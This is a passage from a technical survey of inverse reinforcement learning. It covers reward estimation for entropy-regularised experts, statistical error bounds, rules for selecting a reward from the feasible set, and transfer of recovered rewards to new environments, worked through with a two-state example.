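We can apply the finite-horizon results to a discounted problem by cutting it off after T steps. The rewards after the cutoff have a discounted value of at most γ^T R_max/(1−γ) at the start. With γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, this bound is 10 × 0.9^T, which falls below 0.1 after 44 steps. With γ = 0.99, it takes 688 steps. The finite-horizon results allow the reward to change from step to step, so we can account for discounting by multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t.

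This makes the bounds larger. At γ = 0.9, the usual effective horizon 1/(1−γ) is 10, but the learner has to set H to 44, which makes H³ about 85 times as large.

A reward that changes from step to step may also be useless for the infinite-horizon problem. Suppose the learner cuts off the two-state example after 44 steps and finds this reward, stated before discounting:

- Staying in s0 earns 0.1 at every step.
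- Moving in s0 earns a lump sum equal to the discounted total from staying there until the end. This is 0.99 at the first step and 0.1 at the last.
- Staying in s1 earns 0 and leaving it costs 1.

The expert's policy is optimal at all 44 steps, because moving in s0 is exactly as good as staying and leaving s1 never increases the return. But in the infinite-horizon problem, staying in s0 forever earns 1, more than any of the lump sums. The expert's policy is therefore suboptimal under the reward from any single step or any average of these rewards. The simple average of the lump sums is 0.80, so under the average reward the expert's policy earns 0.20 less than the optimal policy, which is twice the truncation error.

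Truncation can also exclude rewards that belong in the set. The reward that gives 0.5 for staying in s0 explains the infinite-horizon behaviour, but at the last of the 44 steps, staying earns 0.5 and moving earns nothing. The expert moves in s0, which is no longer optimal at that step, so the learner rejects the reward.

Using scores avoids both problems if the learner considers only rewards that are the same at every step before discounting. With rewards between 0 and 1, the cut lowers J⋆(r) and J^E(r) by at most 0.1 each, so the score changes by at most 0.1. The reward that gives 0.5 for staying in s0 still scores zero for an expert who starts in s0, because the expert reaches s1 long before the last step.

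## Estimating the reward of an entropy-regularised expert

An entropy-regularised expert's action probabilities determine the reward apart from shaping. An observer who adds a normalisation, such as a known reward for one action in each state, therefore has a single reward to estimate instead of a whole set. Most methods do this in two stages:

1. Estimate the policy from the recorded actions, and take its logarithm.
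2. Solve a linear equation, similar to the Bellman equation, for the shaping term that makes the reward satisfy the normalisation.

The first stage, predicting the action from the state, is an ordinary classification problem. The second stage also requires the transition law, or recorded transitions from which to estimate it.

### Why rare actions cause most of the error

Suppose the expert visits a state n times and plays an action there with probability p. If the observer estimates p by the action's observed frequency, the logarithm of the estimate has a standard error of about √((1 − p)/(np)). With 1,000 visits, the standard error is about 0.03 for an action played half the time and 0.31 for one played 1% of the time. Reaching the same standard error for the rarer action takes about 99,000 visits.

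The recovered reward contains λ log π, so its error includes this error multiplied by λ. If a state has two actions whose Q-values differ by Δ, the error for the worse action is λ e^(Δ/2λ)/√n, which is smallest when λ is half of Δ. The error grows when λ is much larger, because the expert chooses almost at random, and when λ is much smaller, because the expert almost never plays the worse action. If an action never appears in the recordings, as is likely for staying in s0 in the two-state example at λ = 0.1, its estimated log-probability is minus infinity. In practice, observers therefore impose a minimum probability, which replaces the infinite error with a bias.

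How much rare actions affect the average error depends on how we weight the errors. If we weight each squared error by the probability p that the expert plays the action, the action contributes p × (1 − p)/(np), or (1 − p)/n. The 1% action then contributes only about twice as much as the 50% action, although its squared error is about 100 times as large. Most of the guarantees below use this weighting, so they allow large errors in the rewards for rare actions. These errors could mislead an agent that uses the estimated reward and plays those actions often.

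### Classification and a few regressions

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) presents a two-stage method called GenPQR (Generalized Policy-to-Q-to-Reward). Its normalisation fixes the average reward in each state under a reference policy μ that the observer chooses:

Σ_a μ(a | s) r(s, a) = g(s), where g is known.

If μ always plays one action, this is the anchor-action assumption. If μ plays all actions equally often and g is zero, the rewards in each state add up to zero. With λ = 1, the method is:

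1. Train a classifier to obtain û(s, a), an estimate of log π(a | s).
2. Solve Q(s, a) = û(s, a) − g(s) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) W(s′), where W(s) is the average of Q(s, a) under μ.
3. Return r̂(s, a) = Q(s, a) − W(s) + g(s).

Substituting the second step into the third gives r̂ = û − W(s) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) W(s′). This is the log-policy plus a shaping term with value function −W, so r̂ fits the estimated policy. Since Q − W averages to zero under μ, the average of r̂ is g, as required.

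In the example, suppose the observer knows that the two actions' rewards average 0 in s0 and 1 in s1. With the true log-probabilities, the second step gives W = −12.41 in s0 and −13.41 in s1, and the third step gives the true reward for every action.

With many states, the observer can solve the equation by fitted Q-evaluation. The method starts with Q = 0, computes the right-hand side for each recorded transition, and fits a regression that predicts the results from the state and action. The fitted function becomes the new Q, and the process repeats. Each round multiplies the error left from the initial guess by γ, so reducing it to 1% of its original size takes 44 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99.

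Choosing the Q that minimises the squared difference between the two sides of the equation across the recorded transitions seems simpler, but gives a biased answer. Kang explains this bias for the similar equation that includes the log-sum-exp. A single recorded next state gives an unbiased estimate of the right-hand side, but squaring the difference adds γ² times the variance of the next state's value. If that value is equally likely to be 0 or 10, this adds about 20 to the loss even for the correct Q, so minimising the loss favours functions that give the two states more similar values. Fitted Q-evaluation avoids this bias because it holds the next state's value fixed during each regression.

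### How the reference policy affects the error

The choice of μ also affects how errors in the log-policy accumulate. Suppose the observer knows the transition law and has recorded 1,000 visits to each state in the example. The table gives the standard error of the estimated reward for moving in s0 when γ = 0.9 and λ = 1.

| What the observer knows | Standard error |
|---|---|
| The reward for staying in each state | 0.55 |
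| The average reward of the two actions in each state | 0.04 |

Both observers have correct information and estimate the same reward, but the first needs about 170 times as much data to match the second. An agent that always stays in s0 encounters the same error in log π(stay | s0) at every step, so the error is multiplied by 10. Under the uniform policy, the distribution of next states is the same from either state, so most of the accumulated error cancels.

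GenPQR's general bound allows for the worst case. It measures the root-mean-square error in the reward, weighted by how often the state-action pairs appear in the data:

error in r̂ ≤ √C₁ [ error in solving for Q + (1 + γ√C₂/(1 − γ)) × error in û ].

C₁ is the largest ratio of μ(a | s) to π(a | s), so if the expert plays an anchor action 1% of the time, C₁ is at least 100. C₂ is C₁ multiplied by two measures of how well the recorded states cover those that the reference policy would visit. C₁ and C₂ both equal 1 if the expert follows the reference policy and the data come from its long-run distribution.

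With fitted Q-evaluation, the bound has three main parts. One is the error of the chosen family of regression functions, which doesn't shrink with more data. The other two typically shrink as 1/√n, where n is the number of transitions. The part from the classifier also contains 1/√p_min, where p_min is the smallest probability that either the expert or the estimated policy assigns to any action. All three grow as 1/(1 − γ).

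The paper compares GenPQR with DeepPQR, a 2020 method by Geng and colleagues that learns an anchor value only from transitions where the expert plays the anchor action. Both methods used the same estimated policy in a simulated environment where the anchor action's true reward was zero. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated reward, averaged over 100 runs.

| Recordings | Share of anchor actions | DeepPQR | GenPQR |
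|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16% | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

GenPQR helps most when anchor observations are scarce. With 40 actions and 2,500 recordings, DeepPQR's error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

Another test replaced the anchor with a separate sample of states and noisy rewards, without actions, which is enough to estimate the expert's average reward in each state. With 5,000 of these extra recordings, using that average as g and the expert's policy as μ reduced GenPQR's error from 0.443 to 0.210. With only 100, the two normalisations did about equally well. The normalisation is true in these simulations, so they measure sampling error but not the error a false normalisation would cause.

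### The least-squares representative

Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, pick a reward without assuming that any part of it is known. Among all the rewards that fit the policy, they choose the one with the smallest average square under the expert's long-run distribution of states and actions. To find it, they choose the function f that minimises

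E[ ( λ log π(A | S) + f(S) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | S, A) f(s′) )² ].

The solution is unique. In the two-state example, it gives 0.27 for staying in s1, −0.17 for moving in s0, −0.22 for moving in s1 and −0.67 for staying in s0. The root-mean-square size of this reward is 0.30, compared with 0.45 for the true reward after subtracting its mean. The expert has no reason to prefer small rewards, so choosing this one is a convention, and more data will not bring it closer to the true reward.

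The observer estimates the policy by penalised maximum likelihood from a single long recording. Suppose the family of candidate policies contains the expert's and has about D free parameters. Let τ be the mixing time, which measures how long the process takes to forget its starting point. If the observer knows the transition law and the long-run distribution exactly, the average squared error in the reward is at most of order

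λ² D τ / N

after N steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The average again follows the expert's own frequencies.

The discount factor does not appear in this bound. Choosing f by least squares removes the part of λ log π that can be written as a shaping term. Applying the same operation to the error in λ log π cannot make it larger, so the error does not accumulate over time.

Belomestny and colleagues' bound also depends less on rare actions than GenPQR's. The first stage controls the relative entropy between the expert's policy and the estimate, which both analyses must convert into a squared error in log-probabilities. If the minimum action probability p_min is 1%, the conversion factor is 2/p_min, or 200, in GenPQR's bound and log(1/p_min) + 2, or about 6.6, in Belomestny and colleagues'. The larger factor therefore seems to come from GenPQR's proof. This is consistent with the earlier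 calculation that no action contributes more than about 1/n to the weighted error.

If the policy has no fixed number of parameters, estimation is slower. Suppose the state has d continuous dimensions and the expert's Q-values have smoothness b, roughly the number of bounded derivatives. The squared error then shrinks as

(λ² A τ / N)^(2b/(2b + d)),

up to logarithmic factors, where A is the number of actions. With b = 2 and d = 4, the exponent is ½, so halving the root-mean-square error takes 16 times as much data instead of 4.

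Belomestny and colleagues prove that no estimator can achieve a faster worst-case rate in N for a related problem in which the observer already knows the shaping function. Their lower bound depends on λ and A in the same way but does not include the mixing time. It doesn't quite apply to the least-squares reward, because that reward's shaping function depends on the unknown policy.

An observer who doesn't know the transition law must also estimate the shaping term from data. Belomestny and colleagues approximate it with a finite set of basis functions and update the coefficients after each transition in a second, independent recording. The guarantee for this version contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ)⁴, which is 10,000 at γ = 0.9, and another factor that can grow quickly with the number of basis functions. The bound that doesn't depend on γ therefore applies only if the observer knows the transition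 law.

### Confidence intervals for policy values

The observer often wants only one number, such as how much more one policy earns than another. The log-policy gives this difference correctly in the original environment without any normalisation. Van der Laan and colleagues use this result to build confidence intervals.

The simplest estimate puts the classifier's log-probabilities and the estimated transition law into the formula for the difference. If the classifier is a flexible machine-learning model, its errors may shrink more slowly than 1/√n and bias the result. The remedy is to add a correction, averaged over the recorded steps:

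α(s, a) − Σ_a′ π̂(a′ | s) α(s, a′) + β(s, a, s′).

α measures how sensitive the target is to an error in log π(a | s). The first two terms compare the recorded action with the classifier's prediction, so they detect systematic classifier errors that affect the target. The function β plays the same role for the transition law, and the observer can take it from existing methods for evaluating policies with observed rewards.

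After this correction, the remaining bias consists of squares and products of estimation errors. If each error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), where n is now the number of independent recordings of equal length, this bias is negligible compared with 1/√n. Under this and other regularity conditions, the estimate is approximately normal in large samples and has the smallest variance any regular estimator can achieve there. The other conditions include that the observer fits the models on separate recordings and that every action's probability stays above some positive minimum.

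For the value of a fixed policy, α is the discounted number of times the policy takes an action in a state, divided by how common that state and action are in the data. Poor coverage therefore widens the interval, as does a discount factor close to 1. In the example, starting from s0, the policy that always heads for s1 earns 9 more than the policy that always heads for s0. With 1,000 visits to each state and a known transition law, the standard error is 0.55 and the 95% interval is about 7.9 to 10.1. At γ = 0.99, both the difference and its standard error are about ten times as large.

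These intervals can cover several other targets:

- the gain from letting the expert re-optimise after losing some of its options
- the value of a policy under a normalised reward
- a coefficient that summarises a normalised reward, such as the replacement cost in a model of bus maintenance.

Each interval covers one number, so computing one for every coefficient does not give a 95% guarantee for the whole reward function. An interval for a normalised reward covers the true reward only if the true reward satisfies the normalisation. Similarly, van der Laan and colleagues can estimate how an agent maximising log π would fare under a new transition law, but this may differ from how it would fare under the expert's true reward.

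### Fitting reward weights directly, with a finite horizon

An observer who assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features can estimate the weights without first estimating the policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour analyse a method that searches for the weights that minimise the gap between the best achievable total of reward and entropy bonus and the total achieved by the recorded behaviour. At an unconstrained solution, the best policy for those weights has the same average feature totals as the expert.

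Their results apply only to finite horizons. If transitions are deterministic and the model is correct, the squared error in the weights, again scaled by the curvature of the loss, is about λd/n after n complete recordings. With ten features, λ = 1 and 1,000 recordings, this is 0.01. The relative entropy between the expert's distribution over whole trajectories and the estimated one is of order d/n. Earlier error bounds for this kind of method shrank only as 1/√n.

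The theorem assumes that the features and weights are bounded, that the loss has positive curvature in every direction, and that n exceeds a threshold, which rises as the smallest curvature approaches zero. The expert does not have to visit every state. If no weights reproduce the expert's behaviour, the estimate approaches the best available weights at the same rate, but the model still differs from the expert.

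When transitions are deterministic, a matching lower bound shows that the rate for the weights cannot improve by more than logarithmic factors. With random transitions, the method may use more data than necessary. Maximum likelihood might need less, but its loss is generally not convex in that case. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any method can be both statistically optimal and easy to compute.

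This theorem does not apply to a discounted problem cut off after many steps. Multiplying the features at step t by γ^t discounts the reward, but the theorem's entropy bonus keeps the same weight at every step. The modelled expert would therefore become more random over time, whereas the infinite-horizon expert's policy doesn't change.

The table compares the rates for error itself rather than squared error, ignoring logarithms.

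| Source | Target | Rate | Effect of γ | Effect of λ | Coverage needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* | Normalised reward | 1/√n, plus approximation error | 1/(1 − γ) | Set to 1; a smaller λ makes poor actions rarer | Expert's data must cover the reference policy |
| Belomestny and colleagues, known environment | Least-squares reward | √(τ/N) for D parameters | None | Proportional to λ, for a fixed minimum probability | Expert's long-run distribution |
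| Belomestny and colleagues, unknown environment | Least-squares reward | Same policy error, plus approximation error | Up to 1/(1 − γ)⁴ | Policy and approximation errors proportional to λ | Basis functions must be distinguishable in the data |
| Van der Laan and colleagues | One number, such as a difference in value | 1/√n | About 1/(1 − γ) in the example | Set to 1 | Expert's data must cover the evaluated policies |
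| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, finite horizon | Reward weights | √(λd/n), deterministic case | No discounting | Proportional to √λ | Positive curvature in every direction |

### Telling sampling error from non-identification

More data reduces sampling error but does not resolve non-identification. To tell the two apart, the observer can estimate the same quantity under several normalisations and see how the estimates change as the sample grows. The next table shows the results for the expert's reward for staying in s1 minus its reward for moving in s0, a difference whose true value is 1. Each entry gives the value on which the estimates centre, plus or minus one standard error.

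| Normalisation | 1,000 visits to each state | 100,000 visits to each state |
|---|---|---|
| Staying earns zero | −9 ± 0.55 | −9 ± 0.055 |
| Rewards in each state add up to zero | 0 ± 0.05 | 0 ± 0.005 |
| Average reward is 0 in s0 and 1 in s1 | 1 ± 0.05 | 1 ± 0.005 |

Collecting a hundred times as much data makes every standard error ten times smaller but does not reduce the differences between the rows. If the normalisation is false, the confidence interval shrinks around the wrong value. Resampling the recordings would not reveal this, because every resample uses the same normalisation.

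For any one sample, all three normalisations give exactly the same estimate of the difference in value between always heading for s1 and always heading for s0, because the estimated rewards differ only by shaping. The remaining error of 0.55 is sampling error, and four times as much data would halve it.

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the curvature of the loss provides a similar test. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that two sets of weights produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ along a direction of zero curvature. Enough data can determine the weights in a direction where the curvature is small but positive, but no amount of data can do so where it is zero.

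## Choosing one reward from the set

A planning algorithm needs a single reward value for each state and action, so an observer who wants to plan must pick one reward function from the feasible set. Every reward function in the set fits the expert's behaviour, so the observer has to choose using an assumption that does not come from the data.

The choice of reward matters when the observer wants to rank other policies or plan for a new environment, but not when an agent only has to act as the expert did, because the expert's policy is optimal under every feasible reward.

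The rules below apply mainly to optimal experts. The rewards that fit an entropy-regularised expert all have the same gaps between actions, so choosing one requires a normalisation or a convention, such as the least-squares representative.

### The largest gap to the second-best action

Ng and Russell's linear programme looks for the reward under which deviating from the expert costs the most. For rewards that depend only on the state, with a1 as the expert's action, it maximises

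Σ_s min_{a ≠ a1} [ Q(s, a1) − Q(s, a) ] − κ Σ_s |R(s)|

subject to every gap being at least zero and |R(s)| ≤ R_max. The Q-values are those of the expert's policy, so they are linear in R. To remove the minimum, we add one variable per state and require it to be no larger than any of that state's gaps. A similar step removes the absolute values. Standard solvers can then find the answer in time polynomial in the number of states and actions.

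Without the limit R_max, doubling a reward would double the objective, so the programme would have no solution. The penalty κ favours small rewards and, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, rewards that are zero in all but a few states.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* presents the rule as a heuristic for removing degenerate answers such as the zero reward. The rule makes sense for an observer who believes that the expert's actions were much better than the alternatives. But an optimal expert would behave the same way even if each action were only slightly better.

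There are several variants:

- IISc's *Lecture 23* describes maximising the gap between the expert's policy and the second-best policy. This needs a constraint for every rival policy, which means about a million constraints for 20 states and two actions.
- *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a quadratic programme for rewards built from features. It asks the expert's action to beat each alternative by a margin of 1 but tolerates shortfalls, so it still returns an answer if no combination of the features makes the expert exactly optimal.
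- The rule in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, which maximises the experts' lead over a poor baseline policy, is also a linear programme. It suits an observer who knows of a policy that is clearly worse.

### The largest minimum gap

Because Ng and Russell's rule adds up the gaps, a large gap in one state can make up for a tiny one in another. Metelli and colleagues use a rule called MaxGap-IRL, which maximises the smallest gap instead:

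max over feasible r of min over s and a ≠ π_E(s) of [ Q(s, π_E(s)) − Q(s, a) ].

This is also a linear programme if rewards are bounded. The rule is justified when the agent will act in the source environment but has only estimates of the Q-values. If no estimate is wrong by more than half the smallest gap, the expert's action still has the highest estimated Q-value, or ties for it, in every state.

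If the reward may depend on the action, however, the rule returns a reward for copying the expert, whatever the environment. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, and let s be the state where the expert's value V is lowest. Any other action a in s leads to states worth at least V on average, so the gap is at most (1 − γ)V − r(s, a). Since V is at most 1/(1 − γ), the gap is at most 2. The only reward that achieves a gap of 2 in every state assigns 1 to each of the expert's actions and −1 to every other action.

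### The rules in the two-state example

The table applies these rules to the two-state example with rewards between −1 and 1. The gaps are the penalties ζ for staying in s0 and moving in s1. The last column compares two policies that the expert doesn't follow, "always stay" and "always move", when the agent is equally likely to start in either state.

| Rule | Stay in s0 | Move in s0 | Stay in s1 | Move in s1 | Gaps | Value of always staying minus always moving |
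|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0 |
| Ng and Russell, state-only, κ below 1.8 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1.8 and 1.8 | 0 |
| Ng and Russell, any reward, κ below 0.8 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1.8 and 3.8 | 10 |
| Ng and Russell, any reward, κ between 1 and 2.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 and 1.9 | 5 |
| Largest minimum gap | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 and 2 | 0 |

With state-only rewards, Ng and Russell's programme recovers the true reward apart from its scale and a constant. This is mostly due to the restriction rather than the programme, because every state-only reward that favours s1 is a rescaled version of the true one.

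If we extend the programme to rewards that depend on the action, its solution rewards staying in s1 but not leaving it, and wrongly ranks always staying above always moving. The solution also jumps as κ changes. When κ is above 2.8, the penalty outweighs every gap and the programme returns the zero reward.

The reward with the largest minimum gap ranks all policies correctly here, although it doesn't capture that s1 is the better state. The ranking is correct only because the two true gaps happen to be equal. If the true gap for moving in s1 were twice the gap for staying in s0, this rule would still make them equal.

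### The average over the set

An observer who can't tell which reward is true might look for the policy with the smallest average loss over the feasible set. The loss of a policy π under a reward r is J⋆(r) − J^π(r), where J^π(r) is the expected return of π from the start and J⋆(r) is the highest expected return any policy can achieve. J⋆(r) doesn't depend on π, and J^π(r) is linear in r, so the average of J^π(r) over the set equals the return of π under the average reward, or centroid. The policy with the smallest average loss is therefore the one that is optimal for the centroid.

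This requires deciding how much weight each reward gets. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* proves that even equal weight for every reward between −1 and 1 can favour some policies over others. In the two-state example, if we draw all four rewards at random from this range, the expert's policy is optimal about 34% of the time and "always stay" only about 3% of the time. For "always stay" to be optimal, staying has to be almost equally rewarding in both states.

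The paper removes this bias by limiting the values and advantages instead of the rewards. It lets V range evenly over an interval centred on zero and each ζ range evenly from zero to some maximum C. It also rescales the interval for V so that every deterministic policy gets the same total weight. The average V is then zero and the average ζ is C/2. Putting these into the formula for feasible rewards gives 0 for the expert's actions and −C/2 for the others, which we can rescale to

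r(s, a) = 1 if the expert plays a in s, and 0 if it does not.

In states the expert never visits, the paper's algorithm assigns every action 1/A, where A is the number of actions. For an entropy-regularised expert who visits every state, the centroid is log π_E.

Computing the centroid takes very little computation, because the observer doesn't need the transition law or an optimisation. For a deterministic expert, log(n/δ)/p recordings are enough to recover the centroid exactly with probability at least 1 − δ, if each recording has at least as many steps as there are states. Here n is the number of states the expert visits, and p is the probability that a recording includes the rarest of them. With n = 10, p = 1% and δ = 5%, this is about 530 recordings.

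In the example, the centroid is a rescaled version of the reward with the largest minimum gap. An agent that maximizes either one repeats the expert's actions, which may work poorly in a new environment. Averaging the rewards is justified for an observer who knows nothing about the reward beyond the recordings, but the choice of weights is itself an assumption. The weights are spread evenly over rewards for every combination of state and action, so rewards that depend only on the state get zero weight in total. This makes the weights unsuitable for an observer who believes the expert cares about which states it reaches.

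### The worst-case choice

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, start from what the observer wants to do with the reward. Let x be the thing to be chosen, such as a policy or a prediction, and let L(r, x) be the loss from choosing x if r is the true reward. The observer picks the x that achieves

min over x of max over feasible r of L(r, x).

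This minimum is also the largest loss the observer can incur, so the observer can use it to judge whether the data are good enough for the purpose. The paper's theorems are for finite horizons, but the definition also applies to an infinite one.

The observer can let x be a reward and measure the loss by its distance from the true one. Lazzati and Metelli point out that the best x may then lie outside the feasible set. If the expert is optimal and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the constant rewards 1 and −1 are both feasible. No feasible reward is farther from zero than these two, and any other x is farther from at least one of them than zero is. The zero reward therefore minimizes the worst-case loss, whether we measure distance by the largest difference or by the Euclidean norm, but it is useless for planning because it makes every policy equally good.

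The rule is more useful for a specific question, such as how much worse "always stay" is than the expert's policy in the two-state example, starting from s0. The difference is 10 ζ(s0, stay), which can be anything from 0 to 20 when rewards lie between −1 and 1. The worst-case rule gives the midpoint, 10, which can be wrong by at most 10, while an arbitrary feasible reward could give an answer that is wrong by 20. The true difference is 9, so the midpoint is off by 1.

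The answer depends on the limits placed on the reward. If the observer assumes rewards lie between 0 and 1, the range is 0 to 10 and the answer is 5, although the true reward satisfies both limits.

Answering questions like this one requires solving two linear programmes, one for each end of the range. Finding the best worst-case policy for a new environment is generally hard, because the observer has to maximise a policy's loss, which is a convex function of the reward. We could solve one linear programme for each deterministic rival policy, but the number of these policies grows exponentially with the number of states.

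For finite horizons, Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm Rob-ReL (Robustness for Reward Learning) estimates both ends of the range from samples. It can combine demonstrations with statements that one trajectory or policy is better than another. The number of samples it needs is polynomial in the size of the problem, but the guarantee requires some reward to satisfy every condition by a margin. No reward can do this if the expert must be exactly optimal, because the expert's loss can't be below zero. The observer must therefore allow the expert some loss.

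Their experiment uses a simulated road with three lanes and a five-step horizon. The observer has one demonstration and five comparisons from Alice, a simulated person who values the objects on the road differently, and estimates how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true value is 0.39, but the feasible rewards give values from −0.62 to 1.02. Since this range includes zero, the data do not determine which policy Alice prefers. Rob-ReL returns 0.2 with a largest possible error of 0.82, which reveals this uncertainty. That is a good reason to use the worst-case rule when a wrong decision would have serious consequences.

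### A test on 200 random problems

Metelli and colleagues ran their sampling algorithm TRAVEL on 200 randomly generated decision problems with four ways of choosing a reward from the estimated set: MaxGap-IRL, a maximum-entropy method, a linear method by Abbeel and Ng, and a random draw. For each, they measured how much value an agent loses by following the chosen reward.

The loss fell faster with more samples under all three criteria than under the random draw. It also fell under the random draw, but did not easily get close to zero. Metelli and colleagues suggest that the random draw tends to select rewards that distinguish less between actions. This fits the argument for wide gaps, since small estimation errors can change which action looks best when the gaps are small.

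The experiment is good evidence that an arbitrary feasible reward is a poor default. It measures only the performance of the resulting policy, so it doesn't show that any of the criteria finds the expert's true reward. Metelli and colleagues don't rank the three criteria. All their experiments use rewards that depend only on the state, so the results may not carry over to rewards that depend on the action. With those rewards, MaxGap-IRL can only lead the agent to copy the expert. Randomly generated problems may also lack the structure that makes real ones ambiguous, such as variables the agent can't influence.

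### Signs of a bad choice

A nearly constant reward is the most obvious warning sign. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* notes that a linear programme with only the feasibility conditions may return a constant reward, depending on how the solver breaks ties. It suggests excluding constant rewards by requiring a positive penalty for actions that no expert takes.

A useless reward can also look informative. In the two-state example, suppose moving in s0 earns 1, staying there earns 0.1, staying in s1 earns 0 and moving in s1 earns −0.9. This is the zero reward plus a shaping term, so every policy is equally good, even though the reward seems to give a strong incentive to go to s1. The observer should therefore check the advantages as well as the rewards. If many actions that the expert never plays have an advantage close to zero, many policies are tied or nearly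 tied, and what the agent does depends on how the planner breaks ties. Metelli and colleagues guard against this in their theory by judging a reward by the worst of its optimal policies.

Conclusions that change with the selection rule are harder to notice, because each rule gives a definite answer. In the table, the difference between always staying and always moving is 0, 5 or 10, depending on the rule and on κ. Across all feasible rewards between −1 and 1, it ranges from −10 to 19. The expert's behaviour therefore doesn't determine which of the two policies is better, and any single figure an observer reports depends on the rule they chose.

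## Using the recovered reward in a different environment

Suppose an observer watches the optimal expert in the two-state example and chooses a feasible reward that gives 0 to the expert's actions and −1 to the others. The observer then gives this reward to an agent in a target environment where the two actions have swapped effects, so that "stay" takes the agent to the other state and "move" keeps it where it is. The agent still chooses "move" in s0 and "stay" in s1, because those actions have the higher recovered reward. If it starts in s0, it stays there forever, and if it starts in s1, it goes straight to s0 and stays there. Under the true reward, it earns 0 from s0 and 1 from s1. An optimal agent would earn 9 and 10, and one choosing actions at random would earn 4.5 and 5.5.

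A reward that depends only on the state would not have failed in this way, because an agent optimising any such reward that favours s1 will go to s1, whichever action leads there.

### What one environment allows

Almost any expert's behaviour fits a reward for copying that expert's policy. For an entropy-regularised expert with policy π and regularisation weight λ, one such reward is λ log π. An agent of the same kind that optimises this reward follows the expert's policy in every environment. So if all the rewards that fit the expert lead to the same behaviour in the target environment, that behaviour must be the expert's own policy. An observer who has watched one expert in one environment and puts no restriction on the reward can therefore be certain of transfer only where copying the policy would work just as well.

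Metelli and colleagues (2021) deal with this problem by assuming that the target's feasible set contains the source's. Every reward that explains the expert's behaviour in the source then also explains what the same expert would do in the target. They consider this assumption unavoidable for an optimal expert observed in one environment, because the behaviour shows which action is best but not how much worse the others are.

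The assumption is very restrictive if rewards may depend on the action. The expert would have to act the same way in both environments, because the copying reward is in the source's feasible set. Every shaping term of the source must also be a shaping term of the target, because the term and its negative are both feasible in the source, and both can be feasible in the target only if the term makes all actions equally good there. The assumption holds, for example, if the target is a slower version of the source, in which every action fails half the time and leaves the agent where it is, and the discount factor rises from 0.9 to 0.947, which exactly offsets the delay.

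The assumption is easier to meet with state-only rewards. It holds for the swapped environment, where a state-only reward is feasible if r(s1) ≥ r(s0), as in the source.

Metelli and colleagues used state-only rewards when they compared reward transfer with behavioural cloning, which estimates the expert's policy and reuses it. Their environment was a 3 × 3 grid with an obstacle in the central square. An agent that runs into the obstacle bounces back with probability p and otherwise gets through. When p is 0, the best route goes through the obstacle, and when p is 1, it goes around. The expert acted in a grid with p = 0.8, and the target grids had p = 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Over 200 runs, the cloned policy did well when the target had the same p as the expert's grid and worse as the difference in p grew. The reward selected with MaxGap-IRL led to an optimal policy in the target grids.

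Without the restriction to state-only rewards, MaxGap-IRL would only have copied the expert in this comparison, and would have failed wherever the copied policy fails.

Small numerical errors in the reward are less dangerous than picking the wrong reward from the set. If the recovered reward is within c of the true one everywhere, an agent that optimises it loses at most 2c/(1 − γ′), where γ′ is the target's discount factor, or 20c at γ′ = 0.9. (Metelli and colleagues bound the loss by way of errors in Q-values, which gives a weaker limit of 200c.)

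### When transfer is exact

An observer who does not know the target transition law in advance may want a reward that works for a range of them. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that if the range includes every small change to some transition law, identifying the reward up to a constant is necessary and sufficient for exact transfer. Their result covers a wider family of regularised experts than the entropy-regularised one, and also covers transfer to new safety constraints.

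No weaker condition is enough. If two rewards produce the same policy under every transition law in the range, their difference must be a shaping term under each law. When two laws differ only in where one action leads from one state, the actions that are the same under both determine the shaping function v uniquely, because the equations for the values of a policy that avoids the changed action have a unique solution. So v is the same under both laws, and the changed action must lead to the same average v under both. This can hold for every small change in the transition probabilities only if v is constant.

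The theorem applies to a target agent that maximises reward plus an entropy bonus or similar term, so every action probability has to be right. If the agent maximises reward alone, only the best action in each state has to be right, and a modest error in the reward may not change it.

A reward can be used in a single target environment without being fully identified. Rolland and colleagues, whose rank conditions test for identification, also studied when data from several experts are enough to train an optimal agent in a new environment despite the remaining ambiguity. For entropy-regularised experts, this ambiguity consists of the shaping terms that the source environments share. Transfer is therefore exact if and only if each of these is also a shaping term in the target.

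A rank calculation can check this. Let B₁ and B₂ be the matrices that stack I − γP_a over all actions in two source environments, and let B₃ be the same matrix for the target. The requirement is that the block matrix with rows

[ B₁ , −B₂ , 0 ] and [ B₁ , 0 , −B₃ ]

has a rank exactly S higher than the rank of [ B₁ , −B₂ ].

Suppose, for example, that the experts' behaviour identifies the reward except for a bonus that depends on the weather. If the agent can't influence the weather in the target environment either, the bonus is a shaping term there, so the ambiguity doesn't affect which policies are optimal. If the agent has some control over the weather in the target, leaving out the bonus can change which policies are optimal.

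Skalse and Abate reach a much more pessimistic conclusion, partly because they also let the reward depend on the next state. They prove that a reward learned under one transition law is never guaranteed to have the right optimal policies under another, even if the two laws differ in only one state. The same is true if only the discount factor changes, unless actions have no effect on the next state. For any expert behaviour, some of the rewards that fit it disagree as much as possible about how to rank policies in the target environment.

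The results rest on different assumptions:

| Result | Expert | What the reward may depend on | Target | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
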